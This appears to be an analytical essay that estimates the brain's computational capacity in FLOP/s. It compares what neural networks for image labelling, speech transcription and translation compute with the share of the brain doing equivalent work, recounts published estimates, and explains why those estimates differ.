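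Adversarial examples are harder to convert into a number. An attacker can make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich by changing the picture very slightly, and some unaltered photographs fool networks too. When Carlsmith wrote, it was still an open question whether people have comparable weaknesses. Greater robustness may not require a larger network. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important, and the networks' sensitivity to these attacks became more like a person's, with no change to C.

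ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes, while people can recognise 30,000 kinds of object, by one generous estimate, and about 5,000 individual faces. Expanding GoogLeNet to 30,000 classes would add only about 2% to its total arithmetic, because computing the final scores is such a small part of it. However, the network might also need better features to tell so many classes apart, which could require far more arithmetic.

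The correction for resolution depends on where in the eye one counts. The LessWrong post compares 120 million rods with a quarter of a million pixels, a factor of nearly 500. Carlsmith's comparison uses the million fibres of the optic nerve and gives a factor of about seven, which he rounds up to ten. His choice seems better for the cortex, because the retina compresses the signal before it reaches the cortex. People also see sharply only near the centre of gaze, so they miss much of the apparent detail in a scene at any one moment.

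Detecting objects takes more computation than classifying a picture, because a detector has to name several objects and mark where each one is, while a classifier gives the whole picture one label. EfficientDet-D7, one of the best detectors of 2020, uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per picture, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Detection also needs an f larger than 10^-3, since locating every object must take more of the visual cortex than naming one. Keeping f at 10^-3 would wrongly raise B 300-fold as well, but nobody knows whether detection takes three times as much of the visual cortex or 300 times as much.

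The vision scientist Kate Storrs told Carlsmith that naming the main object is a tiny part of what the visual system can do. She saw core vision as understanding the world as a space of objects that one can move through. But she thought it was hard to say how much of the visual system's task an image-recognition network captures, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020).

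### Machine vision in 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words, have closed some of these gaps and don't need a fixed list of categories. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) studied a decade of such models. It found that the recent ones describe scenes much as people do and detect most of the objects, while the earlier ones' descriptions of the same pictures were worse than the worst human descriptions.

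The strongest models also handle puzzles that used to need specialised programs. *AdaLoop* (2026) includes 24 visual tasks such as completing jigsaws, counting points and folding shapes. GPT-6 Astra gets 92.6% right on the standard version and 80.6% on problems outside the usual range. Gemini 4 Argon gets 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 gets 71.3% and 48.7%. Unfamiliar material therefore lowers GPT-6 Astra's score by 12 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 22.6.

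People remain well ahead on *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether a viewer can combine local cues into a whole. On one set of 60 items, two people averaged 67%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and GPT-5.5 18%. The gap varies widely by type of item, and on one type the best model scored 88%, above the human average of 71%. Two people are a small sample, and the matched test did not include GPT-6 Astra.

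Models are also weak at following someone's gaze. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) tested people and GPT-5.2 on which of four objects a person in a photograph was looking at. People were right 76% of the time and GPT-5.2 31%, while guessing would give 25%. With two objects, people scored 94% and GPT-5.2 scored 64%. Children learn to follow gaze early, and ImageNet doesn't test for it.

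In 2026, machine vision is therefore at human level for labelling photographs and for answering many questions about what a picture contains, but not yet for some judgements that people make without effort.

### What the stronger models cost

Labelling pictures at a fixed accuracy now takes very little computation. *Collaboration of Experts* (2021) describes a system that uses a set of small networks and stops early on easy pictures. It labels 80.0% of pictures correctly with one guess each, using an average of 100 million FLOP per picture, a tenth of what EfficientNet-B2 needs for 80.1%.

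The last few points of accuracy take a lot of computation. In the *CoAtNet* family, the smallest network labels 81.6% of pictures correctly at 4.2 billion FLOP per picture. A version that uses 86 times as much computation, and was also trained on more data, reaches 88.1%. CoAtNet-7 uses seven times as much computation as that version. Many ImageNet pictures have more than one valid label, so a network probably doesn't need those last points to match a person. The LessWrong estimate therefore probably overstates the computation that labelling alone requires.

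Companies rarely publish the size of their leading vision-language models, so nobody outside can count their operations. But one of the six models that beat careful human viewers in Kang and colleagues' study was Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights. If a picture and a question come to about 1,000 tokens, and each weight does one multiply-add per token, an answer takes

3 × 10^9 × 1,000 × 2 = 6 × 10^12 FLOP

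A person who reads the question first and looks freely can't answer ten questions a second. One a second is generous.

The table compares these costs with a 1 PFLOP/s machine, counting two FLOP per multiply-add throughout. The last column is the break-even brain share.

| Network | Task | Human pace | C in FLOP/s | f_PFLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | Naming the main object | 10 a second | 2 × 10^10 | 0.002% |
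| GoogLeNet | Naming the main object | 10 a second | 3 × 10^10 | 0.003% |
| CoAtNet-7 | Naming the main object | 10 a second | 5 × 10^13 | 5% |
| EfficientDet-D7 | Finding and naming several objects | 10 a second | 6 × 10^12 | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Answering a question about a picture | 1 a second | 6 × 10^12 | 0.6% |

The last row seems the most informative because its task is broad enough to make f less uncertain. Answering a question about a picture takes vision, language and some reasoning. R would be 10 if this took the equivalent of the whole visual cortex, which has about 6% of the brain's neurons, and 1 if it took a tenth of that.

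These figures somewhat favour the model, because people saw the pictures at a fixed size on a screen and couldn't zoom in. Of the items that the stronger models got right and most of the careful viewers got wrong, 76% came from three of the ten question sets, where small details in large pictures may have been too small for people to see. Kang and colleagues warn against treating their human scores as a ceiling. A model that answers these questions well may still fail at tasks involving gaze.

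### Do image networks resemble the visual cortex?

Drexler's guess at f relies on a resemblance between neural networks and the visual cortex, and for several years the evidence for that resemblance grew stronger. Yamins and colleagues (2014) trained a network only to sort objects into categories, then used its units to predict how neurons in monkeys respond to pictures. Carlsmith reports that the network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, nearly twice as much as the best rival models. The layer below did about as well for V4, an intermediate area.

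Cadena and colleagues (2019) similarly found that a network trained only to classify images explained 51.6% of the explainable variance in V1. A smaller network that they trained directly on the recordings explained slightly less, 49.8%.

Image networks and the visual cortex also detect similar features. Early layers of image networks contain detectors for lines and edges at different angles, like those in V1, and later layers detect curves. Researchers have used a network to design pictures that make V4 neurons fire faster than any natural image does. Yamins and DiCarlo suggested that the similarities arise because there may be only a few efficient ways for a layered network to learn to recognise objects, and evolution and engineers have found the same ones.

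More accurate networks resemble the brain more closely, but only up to a point. Linsley and colleagues found that the trend reverses once a network labels about 70% of ImageNet images correctly with one guess. Networks at that accuracy explained about half of the variance in neurons' responses in the inferotemporal cortex, and more accurate ones explained less. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people at labelling images, predicted these responses no better than a small network from 2019.

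The networks also seem to rely on different parts of a picture than people do. Linsley and colleagues had people mark the parts that matter for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected a network's answer. Agreement was highest for networks well below the top accuracy, and the most accurate ones often used backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in perceptual grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as belonging together. The most accurate model got 84% right, against 72% for people, but several less accurate models matched people's choices more closely.

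Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. In every kind of recording, the match improved with more training computation and then levelled off, whereas the smaller study by Linsley and colleagues found that the match declined among the best networks. Adding training pictures improved the match more than adding weights did. Neither study found that making a network still larger brings it closer to the brain.

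The plateau may be partly due to the measure. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared how well networks predict activity in the human visual cortex with how well one person's brain predicts another's. In almost every region, the best networks predicted activity at least as well as another person's brain did. Very different networks also got nearly the same score, so the test can't show which of them works like a brain.

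Networks may not resemble human vision in its early stages either, though Drexler's argument is strongest there. In *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision*, Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues (2025) checked three small networks against ten basic facts about human sensitivity to colour, contrast and pattern. The network built around the known stages of human vision did best, and one trained to divide pictures into regions did worst. Three networks are too few for a general conclusion, but the result shows that training on a useful visual task doesn't always produce human-like early vision.

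None of this affects C, because, as Carlsmith points out, a network can match people at a task without making the same mistakes, let alone working the same way. It does affect f. For GoogLeNet, shared features give at least some reason to think that a noticeable part of the visual cortex does equivalent work. It classifies just under 70% of ImageNet images correctly, close to the accuracy at which the match with the inferotemporal cortex peaked. For a network like CoAtNet-7, most of the extra computation improves accuracy without making the network measurably more like the brain, so there is little reason to think that the brain does a matching amount of extra work.

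The comparison requires a network that both resembles the cortex and performs about as well as a human, but the networks with the best claim to share features with the cortex are small and do poorly on unfamiliar photographs. The models that come closest to human performance are larger, and their resemblance to the cortex no longer helps in judging what share of the brain they match.

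## Speech, sound localisation and translation

Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute gives a 1 PFLOP/s machine an R of 1,000 for transcribing speech and 100 for translating text, which favours the machine at least as much as his vision case does. The systems behind these figures date from 2015 and 2016, and their designers published the layer sizes, so anyone can check the arithmetic. The brain share f is harder to estimate than in vision, because it is unclear where recognising words stops and understanding them starts.

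### Deep Speech 2

Drexler's speech case uses Deep Speech 2, a system from Baidu. It turns a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. Convolutions pick out local patterns in the chart. Recurrent layers then combine each slice of sound with their output from the previous slice, and a final layer assigns a probability to each possible letter or character.

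Drexler puts the cost at about 1 GFLOP/s for speech in real time. He supposes that the relevant cortex is 1% of the brain and that the task would take a tenth of it:

f = 0.01 × 0.1 = 10^-3

R = 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 1,000

B = 10^9 / 10^-3 = 10^12 FLOP/s

This is one of the lowest published figures for a whole brain, and the machine cost behind it looks too low. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, describe a version for Mandarin that Baidu could run for live users. It has five recurrent layers of 2,560 units. At each step, a layer multiplies its input by one grid of 2,560 × 2,560 weights and its own previous output by another:

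5 × 2 × 2,560² ≈ 66 million multiply-adds

Another layer of the same width adds 7 million multiply-adds, and scoring about 6,000 Chinese characters adds 15 million. The network runs one step every 40 milliseconds, so it does about 2.2 billion multiply-adds a second, or 4.4 GFLOP/s.

The English version, which produced the accuracy figures, is larger. It has 100 million weights and uses nearly all of them once per step. If the spectrogram has a slice every 10 milliseconds, as is usual, the network takes a step every 30 milliseconds. Using each weight once per step would take 6.7 GFLOP/s, but the convolutions reuse their weights at many pitches, which brings the total to about 8 GFLOP/s.

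The training figures provide a check on this count. Baidu trained its English models on 11,940 hours of speech, going through the set 20 times. Its 16 chips together sustained about 50 teraFLOP/s for three to five days, or 1.3 × 10^19 to 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP. Training on a piece of speech takes about three times as much arithmetic as transcribing it, so transcription should need 5 to 8 GFLOP/s.

Drexler's figure is therefore too low by a factor of four to eight, which is too large an error to come from his rounding. Correcting it while keeping his brain share lowers R from 1,000 to between 125 and 230.

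The count also leaves out a table that Deep Speech 2 uses to check its guesses. The table records how common each of about 850 million short word sequences from the web is. For one English network, it cut the share of words the network got wrong from 14.9% to 9.5%. Looking up a sequence takes memory and time but almost no FLOP, so this improvement adds almost nothing to C.

### Who counts as a human transcriber?

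Amodei and colleagues compared the system with workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the researchers kept the better transcript. The table gives the percentage of words the system and the workers got wrong on some of the English tests.

| Test | Deep Speech 2 | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud (1992 set) | 3.60 | 5.03 |
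| Audiobooks, clean set | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, harder set | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Real background noise | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| Artificially added noise | 45.05 | 31.33 |

The machine matched the workers on clear, read speech but made nearly twice as many errors as they did on speech from a real café, bus or street. Taking the better of two attempts makes the workers look more accurate, but they were not professionals, and one can't tell from their scores how well a careful listener would do.

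They also spent about 27 seconds on a five-second clip and could replay it. I would still use real time as the human pace, because much of the 27 seconds presumably went on typing, and the brain share is meant to cover hearing and recognising the words.

A year later, Microsoft's system was compared with professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported that the system got 5.8% of words wrong in calls between strangers, against 5.9% for the professionals. In calls between friends and relatives, the figures were 11.0% and 11.3%. IBM researchers argued in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that nobody had reached parity, because expert transcribers who were asked for high-quality work made fewer errors than Microsoft had reported.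 The margins were only 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, so a slightly more careful group of transcribers is enough to reverse the result. Microsoft's system also combined several networks, so its C would be higher than that of any one of them.

None of this tests the ability to follow one voice among several, as people do at a party. The telephone recordings keep the two callers on separate channels, so neither the machine nor the transcriber had to separate mixed voices.

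Deep Speech 2 is thus a fair match for a hired typist listening to clear speech, and f should cover only that task. Making the system robust to noise might not have raised C by much. When Baidu trained one network on 12,000 hours of speech instead of 1,200, its error rate on a noisy test fell from 23.0% to 13.6%, and the arithmetic needed to run it did not change.

There is little evidence for Drexler's 10^-3. Carlsmith mentions Kell and colleagues (2018), who found that networks trained to recognise speech and music can predict activity in the human cortex, much as image networks do for vision. This suggests that the machine and the auditory cortex have something in common, but it doesn't show how much of the cortex the machine's task would need. On the recount, the break-even share is about 8 × 10^-6, or 700,000 neurons. Drexler's conclusion holds unless that few neurons could turn clear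 speech into words.

### Locating a sound

An older estimate from hearing puts the brain a hundred times higher than Drexler's speech case does. Carlsmith's survey, which Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy) now hosts, lists it beside Drexler's two under "Other functional method estimates". It comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 used software by the engineer Lloyd Watts that works out where sounds come from:

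B = 10^11 / 0.001 = 10^14 calculations per second

If a calculation is about one FLOP, R is 10. Carlsmith says that he has not tried to vet any of the three estimates.

Watts's software measures the tiny delay between a sound's arrival at two sensors and combines it with pitch and speech cues to separate the voices on a conference call. Watts supplied the figure of 10^11. Kurzweil estimates that the auditory cortex regions responsible for this task contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Because this share (f) is a minimum, the resulting estimate for the whole brain (B) is a maximum. On his premises, 10^14 is therefore an upper limit, though he treats it as a rough central value.

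The premises are doubtful because much of sound localisation happens before the signal reaches the cortex. According to MIT News, parts of the midbrain are specialised to compare slight differences between the signals from the two ears. The brain outside the cortex and cerebellum has only 0.8% of the neurons, and the circuits that make this comparison are a small part of that. For the delay measurement alone, f could be far below 0.1%.

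But C would be far lower too. Suppose a program splits each ear's sound into 30 frequency bands, samples each band 16,000 times a second and compares the two ears at 30 possible delays. That takes 14 million multiply-adds a second, or about 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s, which is less than 1/3,000 of Kurzweil's figure. This program would do much less than Watts's, which also separates voices. The two errors could cancel, but nobody has shown that they do.

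It is also unclear whether the software matched human performance. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil describes an earlier version of Watts's model, which covered about 15 auditory regions and which Watts had compared with human hearing in listening tests. Kurzweil calls it "at least reasonably accurate", which is a weaker claim than human-level performance. MIT News reports that computer models of localisation had sometimes worked well in quiet, idealised settings but never amid real noise and echoes, until a team at MIT turned to convolutional networks. I give this estimate less weight than the speech one because its figure for the computation required comes from a statement by the software's designer, not a published design.

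### Google's translation system

Drexler's translation case uses the system that Google introduced in 2016. He puts its cost at 100 GFLOP/s for one sentence a second and supposes that a person uses as much as 1% of current brain activity on the equivalent work:

R = 10^-2 / 10^-4 = 100

B = 10^11 / 10^-2 = 10^13 FLOP/s

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) gives enough detail for a recount. The system splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of about 32,000. One stack of layers, the encoder, reads the source sentence, and another, the decoder, writes the translation one piece at a time. An attention network connects the two, so the decoder can use the relevant part of the source at each step.

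The layers are LSTMs, recurrent layers with gates that control how much of their earlier state they keep. An LSTM layer of 1,024 units has eight grids of 1,024 × 1,024 weights, so it takes 8.4 million multiply-adds per piece. The encoder has eight layers, but the first runs over the sentence in both directions, which makes nine passes. Together they take about 80 million multiply-adds per source piece, including some extra for the second layer because it receives the outputs of both directions.

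The eight decoder layers take about 97 million per output piece, because most of them also receive the result of the attention step. Scoring all 32,000 possible next pieces adds 33 million. The attention network adds only about a million if the program stores its intermediate results.

The decoder keeps several candidate translations going at once, typically 8 to 12, and picks the best at the end. Each candidate needs its own pass through the decoder, so for a sentence of 25 words, or about 30 word pieces in each language, the amount of computation depends mostly on the number of candidates.

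| Candidates | FLOP per sentence | R at a brain share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 billion | 800 |
| 4 | 36 billion | 280 |
| 8 | 67 billion | 150 |
| 12 | 99 billion | 100 |

Drexler's 100 GFLOP/s is almost exactly the compute needed with 12 candidates. It is nearly three times what is needed with four, and Wu and colleagues found that using two or four lowered quality only slightly. The system also drops poor candidates early, so the true requirements are somewhat below these figures. Drexler's rounding here makes the brain look more powerful relative to the machine, whereas his rounding for speech did the opposite.

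Google's own timings suggest a much higher operation count. Its first TPU, a chip for neural networks with a peak speed of 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, translated 6,003 sentences in 384 seconds. At peak speed, it could have done about 6 × 10^12 operations per sentence, some 60 times the largest count in the table. An R based on the timing would be about 2. However, the attention step ran on the host computer's ordinary processors, so the chip may have been idle for much of that time.

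Adjusting for human pace has the opposite effect, because people translate more slowly than Drexler's pace of one 25-word sentence per second. The English recordings in Baidu's training set average 14.1 characters a second, or about two and a half words, so a speaker needs around ten seconds to say 25 words. An interpreter who keeps up with the speaker works at about a tenth of Drexler's pace. If the 1% describes an interpreter's brain at work, C should be a tenth as large and R ten times as large.

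### Sentences out of context

Drexler says only that Google's system had "reportedly approached human quality", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supported. Wu and colleagues took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each pair of languages and asked bilingual raters to score translations from 0 to 6. Human translations scored higher than the system's in all six directions. The gap was smallest from French to English, where the system scored 5.34 and humans 5.40, and largest from English to Chinese, where the system scored 4.59 and humans 4.99.

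The new system closed about 60% of the gap between the score of Google's older system and the human score. The paper's headline claim describes this as a 60% cut in errors, which can mislead because nobody counted errors.

The human standard was also modest, with human translations scoring only about 5 on average. Wu and colleagues suspect that some raters and translators weren't very skilled, and that raters did not always fully understand the sentences. They describe the sentences as relatively simplistic and leave longer passages for later work.

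Scoring sentences one at a time favours machine translation, because a sentence can be correct on its own but wrong in context, for instance if it gives a person a different title from the one in the previous paragraph. By 2018 researchers were claiming parity with professional translators on Chinese-to-English news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had raters compare human and machine translations, both as isolated sentences and as whole documents. The raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents. Some errors are hard or impossible to spot in a single sentence, and these matter more as translation systems make fewer obvious errors.

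This affects f more than C. Google's 2016 system had no access to the surrounding text, so the equivalent neural work is translating unrelated sentences one at a time. A human translator also keeps the story in mind, but the neural activity this takes shouldn't count towards the share compared with the machine.

### The same calculation with current models

Recent models are more accurate and much larger. NVIDIA's speech recogniser Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2 (2025) has 600 million weights and uses nearly all of them once every 80 milliseconds, which comes to 15 GFLOP/s. NVIDIA reports that it gets about 1.7% of words wrong on the clean audiobook test and 3.2% on the harder one, far fewer than Baidu's hired workers did. Canary-Qwen-2.5B (2025) feeds the sound into a small general language model. If it used all its weights for each of 12.5 slices of sound and about 3.5 pieces of text a second, it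 would need 80 GFLOP/s.

For translation, Google's own successor makes the neatest comparison. TranslateGemma (2026) comes in versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. At one multiply-add per weight for each piece of text, with 30 pieces in and 30 out, the middle version needs

12 × 10^9 × 60 × 2 = 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP

per sentence. The table keeps Drexler's brain shares and his pace of one sentence a second.

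| System | Task | C in GFLOP/s | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2, English | Speech | 8 | 125 |
| Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2 | Speech | 15 | 67 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Speech | 80 | 13 |
| Google's 2016 system, 12 candidates | Translation | 99 | 100 |
| TranslateGemma 4B | Translation | 480 | 21 |
| TranslateGemma 12B | Translation | 1,440 | 7 |
| TranslateGemma 27B | Translation | 3,240 | 3 |

Every R is still above 1, but the margin has shrunk by up to a factor of ten for speech and about thirty for translation.

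The computation needed for speech recognition at a fixed accuracy has fallen, though. In 2020 Google researchers presented a network called Conformer. Its smallest version has 10 million weights and makes about half as many errors as Deep Speech 2 on the clean audiobook test. At 25 steps a second, this version needs about 0.5 GFLOP/s, which gives an R of 2,000. The comparison slightly favours Conformer, because it was trained on audiobooks from the same collection as the test, while Deep Speech 2 had to handle many kinds of speech.

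The larger models do more than their predecessors. Parakeet also writes punctuation and capital letters, which depend on sentence structure. TranslateGemma handles 55 languages and was built from a general-purpose model. It can take in a whole document with little extra computation per sentence, because it can store its computations on the earlier text instead of repeating them. Drexler chose the 1% figure for a system that had none of these features.

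### Where translation stops and understanding starts

Drexler's 1% figure covers vocabulary, syntax and idiom, "but not broader understanding". He adds that the figure applies only as far as such things can be distinguished, and that often they can't.

To translate "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide" into French, a translator has to choose between *il* and *elle* for "it", since a piano is masculine and a door feminine. Here "it" means the piano, so the right pronoun is *il*. If "wide" is changed to "narrow", "it" means the door and the right pronoun is *elle*. This grammatical choice requires some knowledge of pianos and doors. It is hard to say whether the brain activity that supplies this knowledge is part of translation or part of the understanding that Drexler leaves out.

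What the machine does is no clearer. Drexler writes that Google's system uses a very limited representation of meaning independent of any one language. Elsewhere he takes the multilingual version, which seems to represent sentences in a way that different languages share, as a sign of "substantial (though unquantifiable) semantic depth". The first description supports a smaller f than the second, because it implies that the machine does little more than match phrases. Both may be partly true, but choosing a single figure of 1% requires a judgement about how much meaning the system represents.

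Baidu could switch off its speech system's table of word sequences and measure how much worse the transcripts became. The same kind of test isn't possible on a person, because nobody can switch off someone's knowledge of the world and leave their vocabulary and grammar working. Subtracting brain scans of a person reading a sentence from scans of the same person translating it wouldn't isolate the right share of brain activity either, because it would remove the word recognition and grammar that both tasks need and that Drexler's definition includes.

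Because f for translation is uncertain, a range for R is better than a single estimate. If f is between 0.1% and 10%, Google's 2016 system with 12 candidates gives an R between 10 and 1,000, so the machine is ahead across the whole range. The 12-billion-weight TranslateGemma gives 0.7 to 70. Its break-even share is 0.14%, or about 120 million neurons, at one sentence per second, and 12 million neurons at an interpreter's pace.

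## Why the published estimates differ so widely

The table below puts the task-based estimates on one scale, ordered by the lowest whole-brain figure each implies. It uses the figures as published, without corrections such as the recount of Deep Speech 2's arithmetic. An "instruction" or "calculation" counts as one FLOP, and R is for a 1 PFLOP/s machine.

Besides his estimate from sound localisation, Kurzweil made one from a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum. According to Carlsmith, the simulation needed about 10^8 calculations a second for 10,000 neurons, and Kurzweil scaled this up to 10^11 neurons. This probably gives too low a figure for the rest of the brain, because most neurons in the cerebellum have few synapses.

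| Source | Task | C (FLOP/s) | f | B (FLOP/s) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 10^-3 | 10^12 | 1,000 |
| Merkle | Retina, centre against surround | 10^10 | 10^-4 to 10^-2 | 10^12 to 10^14 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Drexler | Labelling pictures | 10^10 | 10^-3 | 10^13 | 100 |
| Drexler | Translating | 10^11 | 10^-2 | 10^13 | 100 |
| Carlsmith, low | Labelling pictures | 10^11 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10 to 100 |
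| Moravec | Retina, edges and motion | 10^9 | 10^-5 | 10^14 | 10 |
| Kurzweil | Locating sounds | 10^11 | 10^-3 | 10^14 | 10 |
| Kurzweil | Simulating cerebellum | 10^8 | 10^-7 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Carlsmith, middle | Labelling pictures | 10^12 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^15 to 10^16 | 0.1 to 1 |
| LessWrong post | Labelling pictures, CoAtNet-7 | 2.6 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^-3 | 8 × 10^15 | 0.13 |
| Carlsmith, salamander network | Predicting the retina's spikes | 10^13 | 10^-6 to 10^-3 | 10^16 to 10^19 | 10^-4 to 0.1 |
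| Carlsmith, high | Labelling pictures | 10^13 | 3 × 10^-5 to 3 × 10^-4 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 0.003 to 0.03 |
| Carlsmith, primate network | Predicting the retina's spikes | 10^14 | 10^-6 to 10^-3 | 10^17 to 10^20 | 10^-5 to 0.01 |

C varies by a factor of a million and f by a factor of 100,000, but this variation alone doesn't mean the estimates disagree. Imitating 10,000 neurons should take less computation than translating a sentence, and should correspond to a smaller share of the brain. If C and f always changed in proportion, every task would imply the same B.

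### Two estimates from the same task

Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute and the LessWrong post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* both start from a network that labels ten pictures a second. One arrives at 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain and the other at 8 × 10^15, about 800 times as much. The difference has two parts:

C: 2.6 × 10^13 / 10^10 = 2,600

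f: 3.3 × 10^-3 / 10^-3 = 3.3

B: 2,600 / 3.3 ≈ 800

CoAtNet-7 needs 2,600 times as much computation as Drexler's figure for GoogLeNet, which raises B. The post also assigns the task about three times as large a share of the brain, which offsets a little of the increase. The net increase in B is 3.4 − 0.5 = 2.9 orders of magnitude.

The two brain shares are close partly by accident. Drexler takes 1% of a region that makes up a tenth of the brain, or 0.1%, while the post takes the whole of V1, which has 0.3% of the neurons. If the post had also assumed that labelling needs only 1% of its region, its B would have been 8 × 10^17, and if Drexler had assumed that GoogLeNet does the work of the whole visual cortex, his would have been 10^11. The same two networks could have produced figures almost seven orders of magnitude apart.

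### Where the eight orders of magnitude come from

The figures in the table range from 10^12 to 10^20. Removing the more demanding assumptions one at a time shows how much of that range each one accounts for.

| Estimates included | Range of B | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10^12 to 10^20 | 8 |
| Without the networks that predict the retina's spikes | 10^12 to 3 × 10^17 | 5.5 |
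| Also without Carlsmith's allowance for what image networks can't yet do | 10^12 to 8 × 10^15 | 3.9 |
| Also with GoogLeNet in place of CoAtNet-7 | 10^12 to 10^15 | 3 |

All three steps concern C, and together they remove five of the eight orders of magnitude. The order of the steps affects how much each seems to contribute, but not the total. C is a surprising source of so much disagreement, because an engineer can count it exactly for a particular network, whereas nobody can measure f. But people disagree about which network does what the brain tissue does. Someone who thinks an artificial retina has to reproduce every spike will choose a network that needs 10,000 times as much computation as one that finds edges and motion.

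The lower estimates may still be wrong. If labelling pictures as well as a human really does take a thousand times EfficientNet-B2's computation, leaving out that allowance brings the estimates closer together but makes them too low.

The remaining three orders of magnitude come mostly from f. Merkle's range alone covers two of them, because the neuron counts available to him varied a hundredfold. Better anatomy has since settled the neuron counts, but it has helped little with the harder question of how much of a region's activity a task needs.

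### How errors in C and f combine

Suppose someone estimates C at 10^11 FLOP/s and f at 10^-3, and is 90% sure that each is right to within a factor of ten. The central estimate of B is then 10^14. At worst, B could be 10^12 or 10^16, but only if both errors are large and push B in the same direction.

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their sizes combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

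√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 orders of magnitude

That is a factor of about 26 either way, so the 90% range for B runs from 4 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^15.

When one quantity in an estimate is much more uncertain than the others, it largely determines the uncertainty of the result. Here f is r, the region's share of the brain, times *a*, the share of the region's activity that the task needs. If *a* is uncertain by a factor of 30 either way (1.5 orders of magnitude), C by a factor of 3 (0.5) and r by a factor of 1.8 (0.25), then together they make B uncertain by a factor of 40 (1.6). Knowing r exactly would reduce this to a factor of 38, knowing C exactly would reduce it to 33, and knowing *a* exactly would reduce it to less than 4. A more careful count of the neurons in V1 would therefore hardly reduce the uncertainty in B.

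The errors may also be correlated. If s is the size of each error in orders of magnitude and ρ is the correlation between the errors in C and f, then

s_B² = s_C² + s_f² − 2ρ × s_C × s_f

If both errors are one order of magnitude, a correlation of 0.8 between them reduces the uncertainty in B to a factor of about 4, and a correlation of −0.8 increases it to a factor of about 80.

Uncertainty about how demanding the task is makes C and f positively correlated. A stricter standard for recognising objects requires both a larger network and more brain tissue, so C and f rise together and B changes little. The correlation is negative when someone suspects that networks do only a shallow version of what the cortex does. They will raise C, because a true match would take a bigger network, and lower f, because the cortex must also be doing other things.

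Carlsmith's scenarios for vision follow the second pattern. He pairs the smallest C with the largest f and the largest C with the smallest f, which spreads B over a factor of about 33,000. Swapping the two values of f gives a range for B from 3 × 10^14 to 10^16, a factor of only 33. The swapped version fits the definition of f better, because if C includes the computation for a complete match, f should include all the tissue that a complete match would require.

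### Does agreement across tasks count as evidence?

Drexler's ratios for vision, speech and translation all lie between 10 and 1,000, as does the ratio from Moravec's retina calculation. Drexler therefore argues that a 1 PFLOP/s machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity.

The agreement among the three ratios is stronger evidence if their errors are independent. With the computation recounted, the ratios are about 33, 125 and 100, and their geometric mean is about 74. With each ratio uncertain by a factor of 40 either way, as in the example above, the chance that the true ratio is below 1 is about 1 in 2,000 if the errors are independent and about 1 in 40 if all three share a single error.

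The three ratios probably share much of their error, because Drexler chose all three brain shares. If he tends to overestimate how much of the brain a narrow skill needs, he will do so for every task. The shares are also round numbers close together, two of 10^-3 and one of 10^-2, while the tasks require from 10^9 to 10^11 FLOP/s. Whichever of those two shares he had assigned to each task, the ratios would have fallen between 10 and 10,000, so choosing shares of that size more or less guaranteed a favourable result.

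Moravec's figure is a more useful check because it comes from someone else. A comment on *Estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition*, the original posting of the CoAtNet-7 estimate, quotes his 1976 calculation for the human visual system. He multiplied a million optic nerve fibres by a thousand layers of simple operations and ten images a second, which gives 10^10 operations a second. At 100 instructions per operation, the number he later used for the retina, that is 10^12 instructions a second. If the visual system is a tenth of the brain, B is 10^13, the same as Drexler's figure for vision. But Moravec assumed that each layer of the cortex does as much computation as a layer of the retina, so this is more a variation on the retina estimate than a separate confirmation.

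Another problem is that a task can enter the comparison only if a machine already does it, since otherwise nobody knows C. If brain tissue were far more efficient than existing software at some skills, machines would need enormous computation to match it. Engineers would not have managed that yet, so those skills would be missing from the sample, leaving only the ones that machines do well.

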